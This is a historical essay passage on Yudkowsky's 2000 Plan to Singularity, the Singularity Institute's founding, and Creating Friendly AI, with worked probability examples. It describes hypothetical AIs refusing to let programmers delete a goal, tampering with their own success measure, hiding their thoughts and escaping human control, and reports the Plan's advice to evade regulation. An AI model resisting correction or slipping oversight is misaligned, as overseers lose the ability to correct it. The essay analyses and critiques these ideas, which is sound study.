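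## 2000: a plan to build the AI and the founding of the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky published his strategy for winning that race, *The Plan to Singularity*, on 1 January 2000, the same day as the Principles. It described the technologies, organisation, money and publicity that he thought would lead to a smarter-than-human mind (Yudkowsky, 2000). According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, members of the Singularitarian list had first heard of it in September 1999 under the title "Creating the Singularity". When Yudkowsky announced the finished document to the Extropians, it was 403 kilobytes long and had a target date of 2010, "Assuming we get started soon". He stressed that he was explaining how to change the future, not forecasting it, and that he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan.

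### The race against nanotechnology

The Plan defined success as the existence of at least one mind of greater-than-human intelligence with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. It defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, because a Singularity could then never happen. Yudkowsky thought a war that killed billions would probably count as at least a partial failure.

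In an appendix he explained how to choose between futures, a skill he called navigation. One estimates how an action changes the probability of each possible future, multiplies each probability by the value of that future, and adds up the results. In his example, one action carries a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity. A second action lowers these to 20% and 45%.

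He did not work out the example, but the arithmetic is simple. Let S be the value of a Singularity and N the harm of the war, and count every other future as zero. The first action is worth 0.5S − 0.3N and the second 0.45S − 0.2N, so the second is better whenever N is more than half of S. Anyone who considers extinction at least as bad as a Singularity is good should therefore prefer the second action, which lowers the chance of a Singularity by 5 percentage points but the chance of war by 10. Yudkowsky said that he never did such sums himself, because rough quantities were enough to show clearly which action to take. He concluded from the formula that an action matters by how far it shifts the probabilities, whatever they were to begin with.

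He then estimated when each important technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Close links between brains and computers | 2020 |
| Contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
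| Uploading | 2040 |

With these dates, the argument for building an AI quickly runs as follows:

1. If nobody intervenes, nanotechnology will arrive about ten years before AI.
2. A nuclear or nanotechnological war will soon follow, and it may well kill everyone.
3. Attempts to suppress nanotechnology will only make matters worse.
4. Money and programmers can bring AI forward by ten years, but they cannot bring uploading forward by thirty.
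5. A superintelligence could prevent the war.
6. People should therefore build an AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

For the second step, Yudkowsky compared nanotechnology with nuclear weapons. He thought the Cold War had stayed cold because nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected powerful organisations to develop military uses as fast as possible, keep the technology from everyone else, and use it at once for blackmail or attack. He admitted he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. He knew of no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take.

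### Testing the premises

The first premise failed, because nobody had built machines like Drexler's by 2010, or by 2020. Yudkowsky had started from a date of 2015, which *Wired* magazine attributed to Drexler in 1995, and had turned it into a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. He then moved his middle estimate from 2012 to 2010 because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. Researchers had by then spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms and made chemical bonds by pushing atoms together. But the kind of war he feared needs machines that can build huge numbers of copies of themselves, and he had no estimate of the steps between these achievements and such machines. Many years later, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, still asked what challenges people or an AI would have to overcome to create the technology.

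A wrong date does not make the whole argument worthless, since even a modest risk of extinction would justify a good deal of effort. But the date determined how much haste was reasonable. Suppose that humanity would survive the wait for a carefully built AI with probability s, that such an AI would turn out well with probability c, and that a hurried one would turn out well with probability h. Leaving aside the people who die in the meantime, hurrying is better only if

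h > s × c.

If s is 0.5 and c is 0.8, hurrying is justified if a hurried AI has at least a 40% chance of turning out well. If nanotechnology is far away and s is 0.95, the required chance rises to 76%. The case for hurrying therefore gets weaker the later nanotechnology is expected to arrive, unless care makes no difference and h equals c.

Yudkowsky had defended the premise about suppression in a September 1999 exchange. A correspondent had proposed pursuing uploading and similar technologies while monitoring AI research and curbing it if necessary. Yudkowsky replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* with early versions of the objections he later put in the Principles. He added that an AI project forced to work in secret would have no public supervision and no outsiders to correct its errors.

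His correspondent answered on the Extropy Institute's list that suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, and that without it "we probably wouldn't be here right now". Yudkowsky replied by making an exception for the spread of existing technologies, and he kept that exception in the Principles. He asked "Buy *who* some time?" in response to the correspondent's further suggestion that a frightened government would buy time by tightening security around dangerous projects.

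The answer could have been "us" by the standard of his own appendix. If AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, even an imperfect restriction that slowed nanotechnology by five years would have halved the gap, and a temporary delay can still shift the probabilities. His worry about secrecy is a reason to expect restrictions to do harm, but he gave no estimate showing that the harm would outweigh the benefit.

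Another message on the Extropy Institute's list suggested that a more realistic view of technology would make him less afraid. He replied that he feared nanotechnology in "*inverse* proportion" to how fast it progressed once it existed. He presumably meant that slow progress would give several rivals time to arm, while very fast progress might leave the first developer in control.

The Plan contains very little argument for its remaining premise, that an AI would be safe enough to prefer. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could "afford to be picky, at all," about the kind of Singularity they got. He considered whether minds that began as uploaded humans might be nicer than minds that began as AIs, but doubted that it made a difference. He also argued that supporters of uploading should not sabotage AI, because infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely.

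That is sound advice if the AI has a good chance of being friendly, but finishing it first gains nothing if a hurried AI is about as likely to kill everyone as nanotechnology is. Yudkowsky planned some precautions, beginning with putting a simple version of his interim goal system in AIs that might start to improve themselves. But he treated speed as the main problem less because of these precautions than because of his old belief that a superintelligence would correct its own goals.

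### From a programming language to the final run

Yudkowsky described the seed AI in 1998, and only later realised that a set of programming tricks he was turning into a new language could lead to it. His notes record the moment, before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he thought he could map the whole path.

He argued that a mind was too complex for any single project to build with realistic funding, and that a small team would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. He therefore wanted to spread the work over thousands of people, much as the World Wide Web had grown from a few shared standards that anyone could build on. The core software would be open-source, so anyone could read, use and improve the code. Volunteers had already developed the Linux operating system this way.

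Volunteers alone would not be enough, so he also wanted an industry. Companies had often promised AI that would replace human experts, a promise he called a minefield. He promised only that AI would make software cheaper to write, debug and maintain. Computing already accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies had good reason to pay for such a tool. The tool would have to understand code, so every improvement to it would also be a step towards an AI that could understand its own code.

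The technologies were to follow one another roughly in this order:

1. **Flare.** In this programming language, programs and data would both be in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information. Programmers and AIs could attach notes to any part of a program, for example about its purpose. A first version, Flare Zero, would provide 50% to 80% of the intended functions, and Flare One would provide the rest.
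2. **Aicore One.** This would be an open-source framework with general abilities such as planning, prediction and the analysis of causes. A company that wanted to analyse its cash flow would write only the module for cash flow, and the framework would supply the reasoning. The program would not be able to redesign itself.
3. **Flare Two and Aicore Two.** The AI would become part of the language. Copies of Aicore around the world would also share useful methods through a common pool, so that a trick one word processor had learned could spread to the others.
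4. **A self-optimising compiler.** A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a machine can run. Dan Clemmensen, another Singularitarian, had suggested one that could improve itself. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI would translate freely between Flare, other languages and machine code. It could then understand every part of its own program and make it faster.
5. **Aicore Three.** The modules would learn to work together without human help, and the AI would start to replace its own code.
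6. **Elisson.** This was the seed AI itself. A central research team would take the best version of Aicore, explain the whole design to it and give it the goal of thinking better.

When Elisson seemed able to reach superintelligence, the Institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer. Yudkowsky imagined using it for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If the hardware proved too weak, the team would continue its research and try again on a better machine.

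By January 2000, Yudkowsky had dropped an earlier idea for this final run, mainly because such a public run would attract protest and regulation. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described a monthly "Planetary Computing Day", on which people worldwide would donate their computers' spare capacity to a charity. The Singularity Institute would start the custom, Singularitarians would run it, and in July 2007 the Institute would ask for a day of its own. Its press release would mention a test of an AI, using plenty of technical jargon but not the word "Singularity".

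After the run succeeded, the AI would need a way to act in the physical world. Yudkowsky suggested a small laboratory in the Institute's basement with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected a superintelligence to develop full molecular nanotechnology with this equipment in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, though he added that he was no expert and could be "totally off base". Tiny machines would then spread unnoticed around the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

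The AI would save humanity from nanotechnology by developing it first and using it on everyone. Machines that could disarm every army could also kill everyone, so putting them under the control of one AI instead of many owners would be safer only if the AI had good goals.

Yudkowsky called his schedule a set of wild guesses. He hoped to release Flare Zero within six months to a year, and a version stable enough for AI work within one to two years. An Aicore that did something impressive would follow two to three years after he handed Flare over to others. He did not expect many users for four years, which he said made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a touch unrealistic. Those four years would produce a language and a programming tool, leaving six years for creativity, full self-understanding and superintelligence, for which he made no schedule. Flare was still half a megabyte of notes without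 a finished design, and he confessed to "aggravated vaporware", advertising a product that did not exist.

He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come before AI. The priority would then be survival stations in space, so that some people would outlive a war. Programmers could also design a seed AI beforehand for the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible, and run it as soon as those computers existed. He suggested storing AI knowledge in Australia in case of a nuclear war.

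### Staff, money and control

The organisation behind all this was to be a charity. Yudkowsky thought that investors would insist on keeping the technology secret and want a profit too soon, and that founding a successful company would take more time than the world had. He expected most of the money to come from rich individuals, usually in Silicon Valley, and from private foundations. He described four sizes of Institute and warned that even the order of magnitude was a guess:

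| Stage | Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000–$12,000 | Legal work and a board of directors, but no regular spending |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| Mid term | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, at least one paid promoter and an office |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, research in cognitive science, mass publicity and a nanotechnology laboratory |

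For comparison, he noted that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed eleven staff in 1999. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, provided $300,000 was available to fund the project for three years. With $30,000, the Institute could begin and hope for more. With no money, three part-time volunteers could still start work, but very slowly. The two programmers were meant to produce early successes that would attract larger donors, and he did not claim that they were likely to bring about the Singularity.

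Yudkowsky worried less about wasting the money than about who would be in charge at the end. He feared that engineers with a working seed AI would report to a board of donors who had once thought the Singularity sounded cool. The donors might then lose their nerve, demand unworkable Asimov laws, or stop the project in favour of uploading. He wanted "whoever knows the most about the seed AI" to decide how to program it, and joked that this meant himself. He didn't want the decision made by the board, a vote of Singularitarians or a referendum of the whole planet, because he considered these engineering questions. To protect the engineers, he proposed that the Institute publish its code and its accounts, including everyone's salaries, so that the staff could leave together and start again elsewhere.

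This arrangement makes sense if there is one correct set of goals and a well-built AI will find it, because outsiders can then only do harm by interfering. But if the builders' choices determine what a superintelligence wants, those choices affect everyone and are more than an engineering question, and a board that loses its nerve might have a good reason. Yudkowsky planned carefully for a frightened board that wanted to stop a good project, but much less for a confident engineer who wanted to continue a bad one. He trusted that nobody who really understood the AI would do anything "blatantly suicidal".

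### Publicity and opposition

Yudkowsky hoped to attract Internet millionaires and gifted programmers without alarming anyone else. He guessed that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one useful Singularitarian, or perhaps a hundred if they were already comfortable with advanced technology. He therefore wanted early articles to go to science-fiction magazines and the technology website Slashdot, followed by a campaign to make the Singularity the favourite charity of Silicon Valley.

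He thought a magazine article should interest readers without frightening them, the websites it mentioned could say more, and specialised documents such as the Plan could say everything. He wanted writers to avoid jumps of more than two of his shock levels. His rule of honesty, "Invariance under the whole story", allowed writers to leave things out as long as readers who later learned the rest would not feel deceived. A writer who expected AIs to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule could be vague about how superhuman minds would help, but could not describe them as a few clever people making scientific advances, because the writer didn't believe that.

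The rule prevents outright lies, but it protects only readers who go on to the other documents. Yudkowsky also advised writers to let readers feel the Singularity's attraction before describing its apparent drawbacks. He thought this was fair because readers could reconsider, and he said it would be wrong to use that attraction to convince anyone there were no risks. Still, most people who saw a magazine article would read about the hopes and never reach the risks, though both would affect them.

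He expected opposition anyway. He advised resisting regulation of AI and, if that failed, evading it. The project should keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or China. If governments banned AI completely, the programmers could continue anonymously, sending one another encrypted code. He also thought that if the project could reach the Singularity without it ever becoming a public issue, "maybe we should".

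Three months before the Plan appeared, he had argued against suppressing AI because a secret project would have no public supervision. Yet he intended to carry out the Plan's last and most dangerous step quietly. Publishing the code and the accounts would let interested programmers find mistakes along the way, but it would give other people no say in whether the final run should happen.

### Three founders in Atlanta

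In the Plan, Yudkowsky advertised for a founder with energy, charisma and a talent for organisation. He was extremely reluctant to take the role himself because he wanted to work on the AI. About seven months later he became one of three founders, along with the Internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins.

*Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of Wikipedia's article on the Institute, says that Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky had met on the Extropians list, where both had been active for several years. It dates the founding to 22 July 2000 and refers to articles of incorporation and bylaws from Atlanta, Georgia. The *Timeline* gives 27 July. The 2005 article omits Sabine Atkins, but the *Timeline* and a later copy of the Wikipedia article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), list her as a founder.

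Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the first funding. Other transhumanists and futurists contributed in the early years, when the Institute existed mainly online. The Institute did not accept donations until April 2001, so for its first eight months it presumably depended on its founders. The Plan's "Silicon Crusade" of technology millionaires had not happened, but Yudkowsky had found the one committed donor he needed to begin.

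### A smaller project

By the time the Institute was founded, Yudkowsky no longer thought that building the AI would require an industry. On 18 May 2000, he announced the second version of his design in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The document was 180 kilobytes long and unfinished, though he described the published sections as complete in themselves. He had hurried to release it before a Foresight Institute gathering, where he hoped to hand over a printed copy.

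On 1 September Yudkowsky declared large parts of the Plan obsolete, and six days later he published version 2.2.0 of the design. He explained in a note at the top of the Plan that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. A private research team would design it in three stages. An AI industry might be unnecessary, and the Institute no longer intended to develop the AI as open-source software. If the problem turned out to be harder than he now thought, the Institute would fall back on the old strategy.

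This reversed the central premise of the Plan. In January he had written that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, but by September he thought a small team might build one. He had written a theory in between, but nobody had built a program to test it. The new view also suited an organisation with very little money, which is a reason to want stronger evidence.

The change had mixed consequences for safety. A private team removed the danger that someone would copy the open-source AI and run it without precautions. But under the old plan, simpler AIs would have been in wide use for several years, and thousands of programmers could have found flaws in the design. Without that period of use, the first serious test of the theory might be the seed AI itself.

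### Tax exemption and the end of Flare

In April 2001 the Institute became a tax-exempt public charity, so American donors could deduct their gifts. In the announcement, which appeared in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed three subjects of current work: seed AI, the Singularity, and Friendly AI, which he described as "goal architectures for benevolence". The Institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI with greater-than-human intelligence.

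The announcement set no deadline and did not mention nanotechnology, but the Institute still planned to build the AI itself. According to the *Timeline*, its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 listed its main purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file these forms after the year they cover, so the word "Friendly" may not date from the founding.

One part of the original technical plan, a new programming language, survived a little longer. In September 1999 Yudkowsky had called the state of programming "simply hideous" and said he would probably have to do something about it before he could build an AI. On 23 July 2001 the Institute formally launched the language, Flare, as an open-source project under Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare was to borrow features from Python, Java, C++, Lisp and several other languages, and its designers had the needs of a seed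 AI in mind. In December the Institute secured the web address flare.org.

The 2005 article *Yudkowsky* says that the Institute quietly shelved Flare less than a year after the launch because its staff had concluded that inventing a new language to solve the problem of AI showed "an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". The *Timeline* puts the official cancellation in 2003. Both may be right, if work stopped well before anyone formally ended the project.

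In the Plan, Yudkowsky had called Flare Zero the easiest and most conventional project on his timeline, and said any competent and creative programmer could take it over from him. He had wanted to start with it because an early success would bring the Institute experience, contacts and credibility. Its failure did not refute his theory of seed AI, since he had never considered the first version of Flare essential. But it was the only part of the sequence the Institute had formally launched, and he had expected the later parts to be much harder. By 2005 the Institute was tentatively planning to write its AI in C++ or Java, which had both been available before he wrote the Plan.

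## 2000–2001: Friendly AI becomes part of the design

Less than two months after the Singularity Institute's founding, Yudkowsky concluded that he had to interrupt his other work to write a web page about Friendly AI. He announced this on the Extropy Institute's mailing list on 14 September 2000, during an argument about how a superintelligence could settle conflicts between people. By June 2001 the web page had grown into a document of nearly 280 pages, and the Singularity Institute was recommending its main ideas to other developers.

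### Goals in case nothing matters

Under the interim goal system of 1998, the AI was supposed to ignore the possibility that no goal is right. By September 2000 Yudkowsky thought programmers could instead give it default goals for that case. The AI would still look for an objective morality and follow it if there was one, but would otherwise act on the defaults.

He explained the change partly by describing his own motives. When he thought interim goals were enough, he would have said he had no other goals himself. Since then he had split his own goals into one set for objective morality and one for subjective morality. He was confident that he could build a Friendly AI because its abstract goals would be the same as his. He also considered the danger that an AI with both sets would discard the default goals and keep only the interim ones. He had moved in the opposite direction himself, which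 gave him "some confidence" that the AI would not do this, though his own experience was weak evidence about a program nobody had written.

The post shows that he had changed his mind by September 2000, but not when. In February 1999 he had already said he would be happy with Bostrom's similar compromise, in which the AI starts with respect for human rights.

Yudkowsky retold the story in two 2008 essays, "That Tiny Note of Discord" and "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth", which describe his younger selves in the third person. In the first essay, the Yudkowsky of 2000 believes that building a superintelligence is right if anything is right, so nobody has a good reason to fight over it. Then he notices that people may still have preferences if life is meaningless, and that they could support a rival project that would respect those preferences. He adds a fallback to remove this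 reason for conflict. In the second essay, he regards the fallback as a plan for an unlikely event and admits no important mistake. But having a fallback lets him doubt his old view little by little without concluding that everything is lost.

The essays and the documents give the same year for the change, and both show that it was limited at first. In the revised Principles of April 2001, Yudkowsky still expected superintelligences to be ethical, and qualified this only by writing that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated".

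Yudkowsky's 2008 essay attributes the change to his wish to avoid a conflict between people, while his 2000 post explains it by the structure of his own goals. Both accounts may be accurate, since he was answering someone else's questions in the post and didn't need to list every reason. He also acknowledged in 2008 that people reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, so the post is better evidence of what he thought at the time. The essays call his earlier self, who held the old view, "Eliezer1997", though he published the fullest statements of that view in 1998 and 1999.

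He later recalled that right actions had seemed to have an indescribable rightness, which he had not tried to analyse because he thought no human could. The fallback meant that he had to try, because a programmer could not put default goals into a machine without describing them.

### What a Friendly AI would have to withstand

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the time it can make plans about the real world until it is far more intelligent than any person. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the release of version 0.9 to 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 to 15 June.

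Because the definition has no upper limit, Yudkowsky excluded any safeguard that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. He compared two people planning a toll bridge. A cautious investor assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use it. A cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Designers of Friendly AI should be cautious in the engineer's sense and assume, among other things, that:

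- the AI goes from its first self-improvement to superintelligence within weeks or hours, which he called a hard takeoff
- it has its own nanotechnology and does not need human cooperation
- the hardware makes errors
- the AI could hide its thoughts if it wanted to
- the programmers have made fundamental philosophical mistakes
- nobody gets a second attempt.

He considered a very fast takeoff the most likely outcome as well as the most cautious assumption.

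Yudkowsky's working definition of friendly behaviour was "volition-based Friendliness". The AI avoids causing pain, death or alteration that people have not agreed to, tries to prevent these, and otherwise tries to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. In his most extreme scenario, a superintelligence he called the Sysop acts as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing someone without permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He argued that such physical power need not mean dictatorship, because an AI would have no evolved tendency to abuse it.

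Yet he regarded the definition as a small part of the problem, which he divided into three tasks. "Content" is getting particular decisions right, "acquisition" is building an AI that can learn what is friendly, and "structure" is building one that wants to learn it. He considered structure the problem unique to Friendly AI, because any intelligent program must be able to learn. If the programmers solved it, their mistakes about content would be small risks, because the AI would look for and correct them.

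### Why an AI need not be selfish

If every mind naturally put itself first, a Friendly AI would be friendly only under constraint and would break free when it could. Yudkowsky therefore spent much of the document arguing that selfishness, resentment and the urge to retaliate come from evolution and not from intelligence as such.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine punching a young AI in the nose. A human's blood would race and their fists would clench before any conscious thought, but the AI would only notice that something had hit it. It might decide to stand elsewhere next time, or ask whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. If it understood people better, it might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. To think of hitting back without any hints, it would have to work out that retaliation changes what other people expect and so prevents later attacks.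 Humans never had to work this out, because those who hit back tended to do better and their descendants inherited the instinct.

On this account, selfishness also comes from natural selection, which works mostly on individuals and so produced minds whose goals revolve around the individual. A designed mind would not acquire such goals unless somebody added them. Yudkowsky insisted that a Friendly AI would differ from a selfless saint because it would have no interests of its own to give up. It might take care of its memory and processors, but only because they were useful for something else, which was also why he took care of his computer.

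He extended the argument to self-serving beliefs. Suppose four equally able people want to lead a tribe of hunter-gatherers:

1. One admits to wanting the privileges.
2. One wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else.
3. One wants to serve the tribe and honestly but wrongly expects to do far better than the others.
4. One wants the privileges and lies about it.

People who sincerely overrate themselves have an advantage when others are good at detecting lies, because they can make splendid promises without lying. Evolution therefore selects for sincere overconfidence. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI without this history would be as likely to favour a tadpole in a puddle as itself, though he allowed that a malfunction might more often affect something inside the AI.

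Some people thought AIs would treat humans well only if humans treated them well first. Yudkowsky agreed that any intelligent agent, whatever its goals, has reason to cooperate with others of similar power. But this reason disappears once an AI is powerful enough to do without people. Programmers would have to deliberately build in any friendliness that lasted beyond that point, and he saw no reason why friendliness that depended on good treatment would be easier to build than unconditional friendliness. An AI that only honoured a bargain might also "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy.

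These arguments are good reasons not to expect an AI to resent its makers as a human slave would. They are weaker for an AI that learns its behaviour by imitating people, since it could pick up human motives without sharing human evolution. They also do not show that an unselfish AI is safe. Yudkowsky's own examples included a traffic controller that runs over pedestrians to increase speeds because it has never considered that this is bad.

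In September 2000, Yudkowsky also accepted that an AI might escape human control without resenting people. Samantha Atkins had argued on the Extropy Institute's mailing list that any intelligent system may rebel if others block its goals. Yudkowsky answered "Precisely", but said that a system trying to be friendly would remove the interference and leave the people alone. He said it would naturally invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of them. People could therefore not rely on control for long, and their safety would depend on the AI's goals.

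### Goals that borrow their value

Yudkowsky called a goal that an AI values for itself a "supergoal", and one that it values only as a means a "subgoal". Opening the car door is a subgoal of driving to work, which is a subgoal of earning money. In the design he recommended, a subgoal gets its value from the outcomes the AI predicts it will lead to. If an outcome is worth 14.81 on the AI's scale, an event with an 83% chance of bringing it about is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the AI learns that the event does not lead to the outcome, the event loses that value.

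A Friendly AI would have Friendliness as its only supergoal. Its other goals, such as controlling traffic, fulfilling requests and improving its own program, would have value only as means to Friendliness. An action that did not lead to Friendliness would have no value, so the other goals could not compete with it. An AI controlling traffic would want fast traffic only because people want to arrive on time, so it would gain nothing by running them over.

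Yudkowsky thought programmers who wanted the AI to concentrate on improving itself would be tempted to make self-improvement a second supergoal. He told them instead to ask themselves why they wanted this and to give the AI the same reasoning, that a more capable Friendly AI could help more people later. The AI could then recognize when improving itself would stop helping anyone.

Some people objected that an AI would turn a useful habit, such as hitting back, into an instinct that would then take over. Yudkowsky answered that human neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so people have to rely on reactions that evolution prepared in advance. A computer that performs billions of steps a second can work out each time whether hitting back serves its purpose. An instinct might save 1% or 0.01% of the computing time, but it would sometimes make the AI hit back when this does harm. An AI that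 judged the instinct by its present goals would therefore reject it.

He used the same reasoning to address what he called "wireheading", in which a mind tampers with its own measure of success. Many people had told him that any superintelligence would eventually maximise its own pleasure. He replied that the AI would imagine that future, judge it by its present goals, see a breakdown in which nobody got any help, and so try to prevent it.

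An AI would not need pleasure and pain to learn. In another of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make a loud noise has watched a thunderstorm through a camera and is 80% sure that flashes of light cause noise. It flashes its monitor and hears nothing. It had expected a noise 95% of the time if the theory was true, so its confidence falls to about 17%, and to about 1% after a second failure. Flashing the monitor is then no longer worth the small effort, so the AI stops, without having felt frustration.

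Yudkowsky was now relying on the principle behind Bostrom's RatioBot to explain why a Friendly AI would stay friendly. According to this principle, a mind judges any change to its values by the values it already has. But a mind that protects good goals this way will also protect bad ones, and all its subgoals will inherit any error in the supergoal.

### Treating what programmers say as evidence

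A young AI would know very little about which actions lead to Friendliness. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to tell it and the AI to treat their statements as evidence. The AI would use Bayes' rule to work out how much each statement should change a belief, based on how likely the programmers would be to make that statement if the belief were true and how likely if it were false.

In his example, the AI gives a 10% probability to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It considers 100,000 possible worlds, and the claim is true in 10,000 of them. In 9,000 of those, a programmer says that curiosity leads to discoveries. In the 90,000 worlds where the claim is false, a programmer wrongly says so in only 9. When the AI hears the statement, it knows it is in one of these 9,009 worlds, and the probability that the claim is true rises to

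9,000 / 9,009 = 99.9%.

The result depends mainly on how rarely the AI expects programmers to say this when it is false. Even if they forgot to mention curiosity half the time, the statement would still be almost conclusive.

Programmers could also use such statements to make the AI persistent. Suppose they tell it that curiosity leads to a valuable discovery only once in a thousand attempts, and the AI gives this statement a 98% chance of being true. Its confidence would fall to 1% only after 8,483 failures in a row. The AI could therefore keep exploring for a long time without valuing curiosity for its own sake.

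This method works only if programmers are honest. If they call statements 99% certain and one in five is false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Exaggerating a warning to make the AI obey would weaken every later warning. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be able to note that it thought a programmer was wrong, and that it was going along only because it was young and unsure. He did not regard this as disobedience.

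In Yudkowsky's design, the AI would at first trust its programmers because they told it that their statements were reliable. He acknowledged that this was circular but did not think it fatal, since the AI could test many of their statements against the world. He did think it limited how far the AI could trust them. If a mature AI learned enough about human nature to see a 0.2% chance that its programmers had fooled themselves about their own reliability, nothing they said could raise its confidence above 99.8%.

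### Why the AI would welcome a correction

The same method could correct the supergoal itself, but only if the AI was uncertain about it. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an example of an AI that is certain of its three supergoals. When a programmer wants to delete the third, the AI refuses, because its future self would otherwise pursue only two of its three present goals. In 1998 he had expected an AI to discard the mistaken goals its makers gave it, but he now thought it might defend those goals against its makers.

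His solution was to treat the AI's description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. He called this "external reference semantics", because the goal refers to something outside the description, much as a map refers to a place. An AI could think about its goal in three ways:

- "I want to achieve whatever my goal file contains." It could then satisfy the goal by replacing the contents with something easy.
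- "I want to achieve this exact list." It would then protect the list from tampering, but also from improvement.
- "I want to achieve the thing that this list describes imperfectly." It would then have a reason to protect the list from accidents and to accept better information about it.

To illustrate the third version, suppose an AI is considering two readings of its goal. Under reading A, it should fulfil every user request, while under reading B, it should fulfil requests unless doing so harms someone else. It gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. It estimates an 80% chance that the programmers will name the correct reading, a 1% chance that they will name the wrong one, and a 19% chance that they will say nothing.

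A programmer now tells it that B is correct. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of B is

(0.3 × 0.80) / (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.240 / 0.247 = 97%.

The AI's confidence that A is the friendly thing to do falls from 70% to 3%, and it starts to act on B. It does not regard this as a defeat, since its aim was to do the friendly thing and it followed A only because it thought A was probably friendly.

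The AI also has a reason to want the programmers' opinion before it knows what they will say. Count acting on the correct reading as 1 and acting on the wrong one as 0. If the AI cuts itself off from the programmers, it follows A and has a 0.7 chance of being right. If it listens, the possibilities are:

| The programmers | Probability with A correct | Probability with B correct | The AI follows |
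|---|---|---|---|
| Say A | 0.560 | 0.003 | A |
| Say B | 0.007 | 0.240 | B |
| Say nothing | 0.133 | 0.057 | A |

The AI is right in the cases with probabilities 0.560, 0.240 and 0.133, which add up to 0.933. Listening raises its chance of doing the friendly thing from 70% to about 93%, so it has a strong reason to keep the programmers' keyboard connected. Yudkowsky argued more generally that uncertainty about Friendliness usually doesn't affect a choice, because it applies equally to all the options, but that it does matter when one option would prevent the AI from learning more. The AI of 1998 also had a reason to find out what was right, but it had no obvious source of evidence, whereas this one could ask its programmers.

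Several things must already be in place for the AI to welcome the correction:

1. **The AI must care about the thing its goal refers to.** An AI that cares only about following A will see the correction as damage. Yudkowsky warned that writing numbers beside goals and calling them probabilities would not be enough. If the programmers' words were the goal by definition, the AI could achieve it by controlling what they typed.
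2. **It must think the programmers know something.** If it expected them to say B just as often when A was correct, hearing them say it would leave B at 30%.
3. **The correct reading must be among those it considers.** Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. If A and B are both wrong, the AI can become very confident in a mistake.
4. **It must not be too confident already.** If the AI starts with a probability of 99.9% for A, the same correction raises B to only about 7%, and the AI continues to follow A. It then gains nothing by listening and has no reason to keep the keyboard connected if doing so costs anything.

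More trust would help with the last of these. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the programmers wrongly call something unfriendly only once in 10,000 cases. If the AI trusted them that much, a correction could overcome even 99.9% confidence, raising the probability of the alternative to about 90%. But an AI that trusts its programmers so much will also believe them when they are sincerely mistaken. The AI can use Bayes' rule to apply its assumptions about people, but the programmers have to get those assumptions roughly right before the AI can correct anything else.

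### Good and bad causes of a goal

An AI that relied on its programmers would eventually consider how they knew what was friendly. Yudkowsky explored this with a traffic AI whose programmers specify a speed for each vehicle separately, always 40 miles an hour. A falling refrigerator then hits all the programmers before they get to vehicle 4,145. The AI has no basis for choosing a speed if it treats their earlier statements as thousands of unrelated facts. But if it suspects a common cause, it can infer that the programmers were following a general rule and assign vehicle 4,145 the same speed. It could also question an instruction to use 39, which might be a typing error.

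Yudkowsky called the underlying influences on a person's morality "shapers". He wanted the AI to learn these, not just memorise the moral conclusions they produced. An AI that understood why its programmers valued human life could apply their reasons to cases they had never considered. It might also notice where prejudice had led the programmers away from their own principles.

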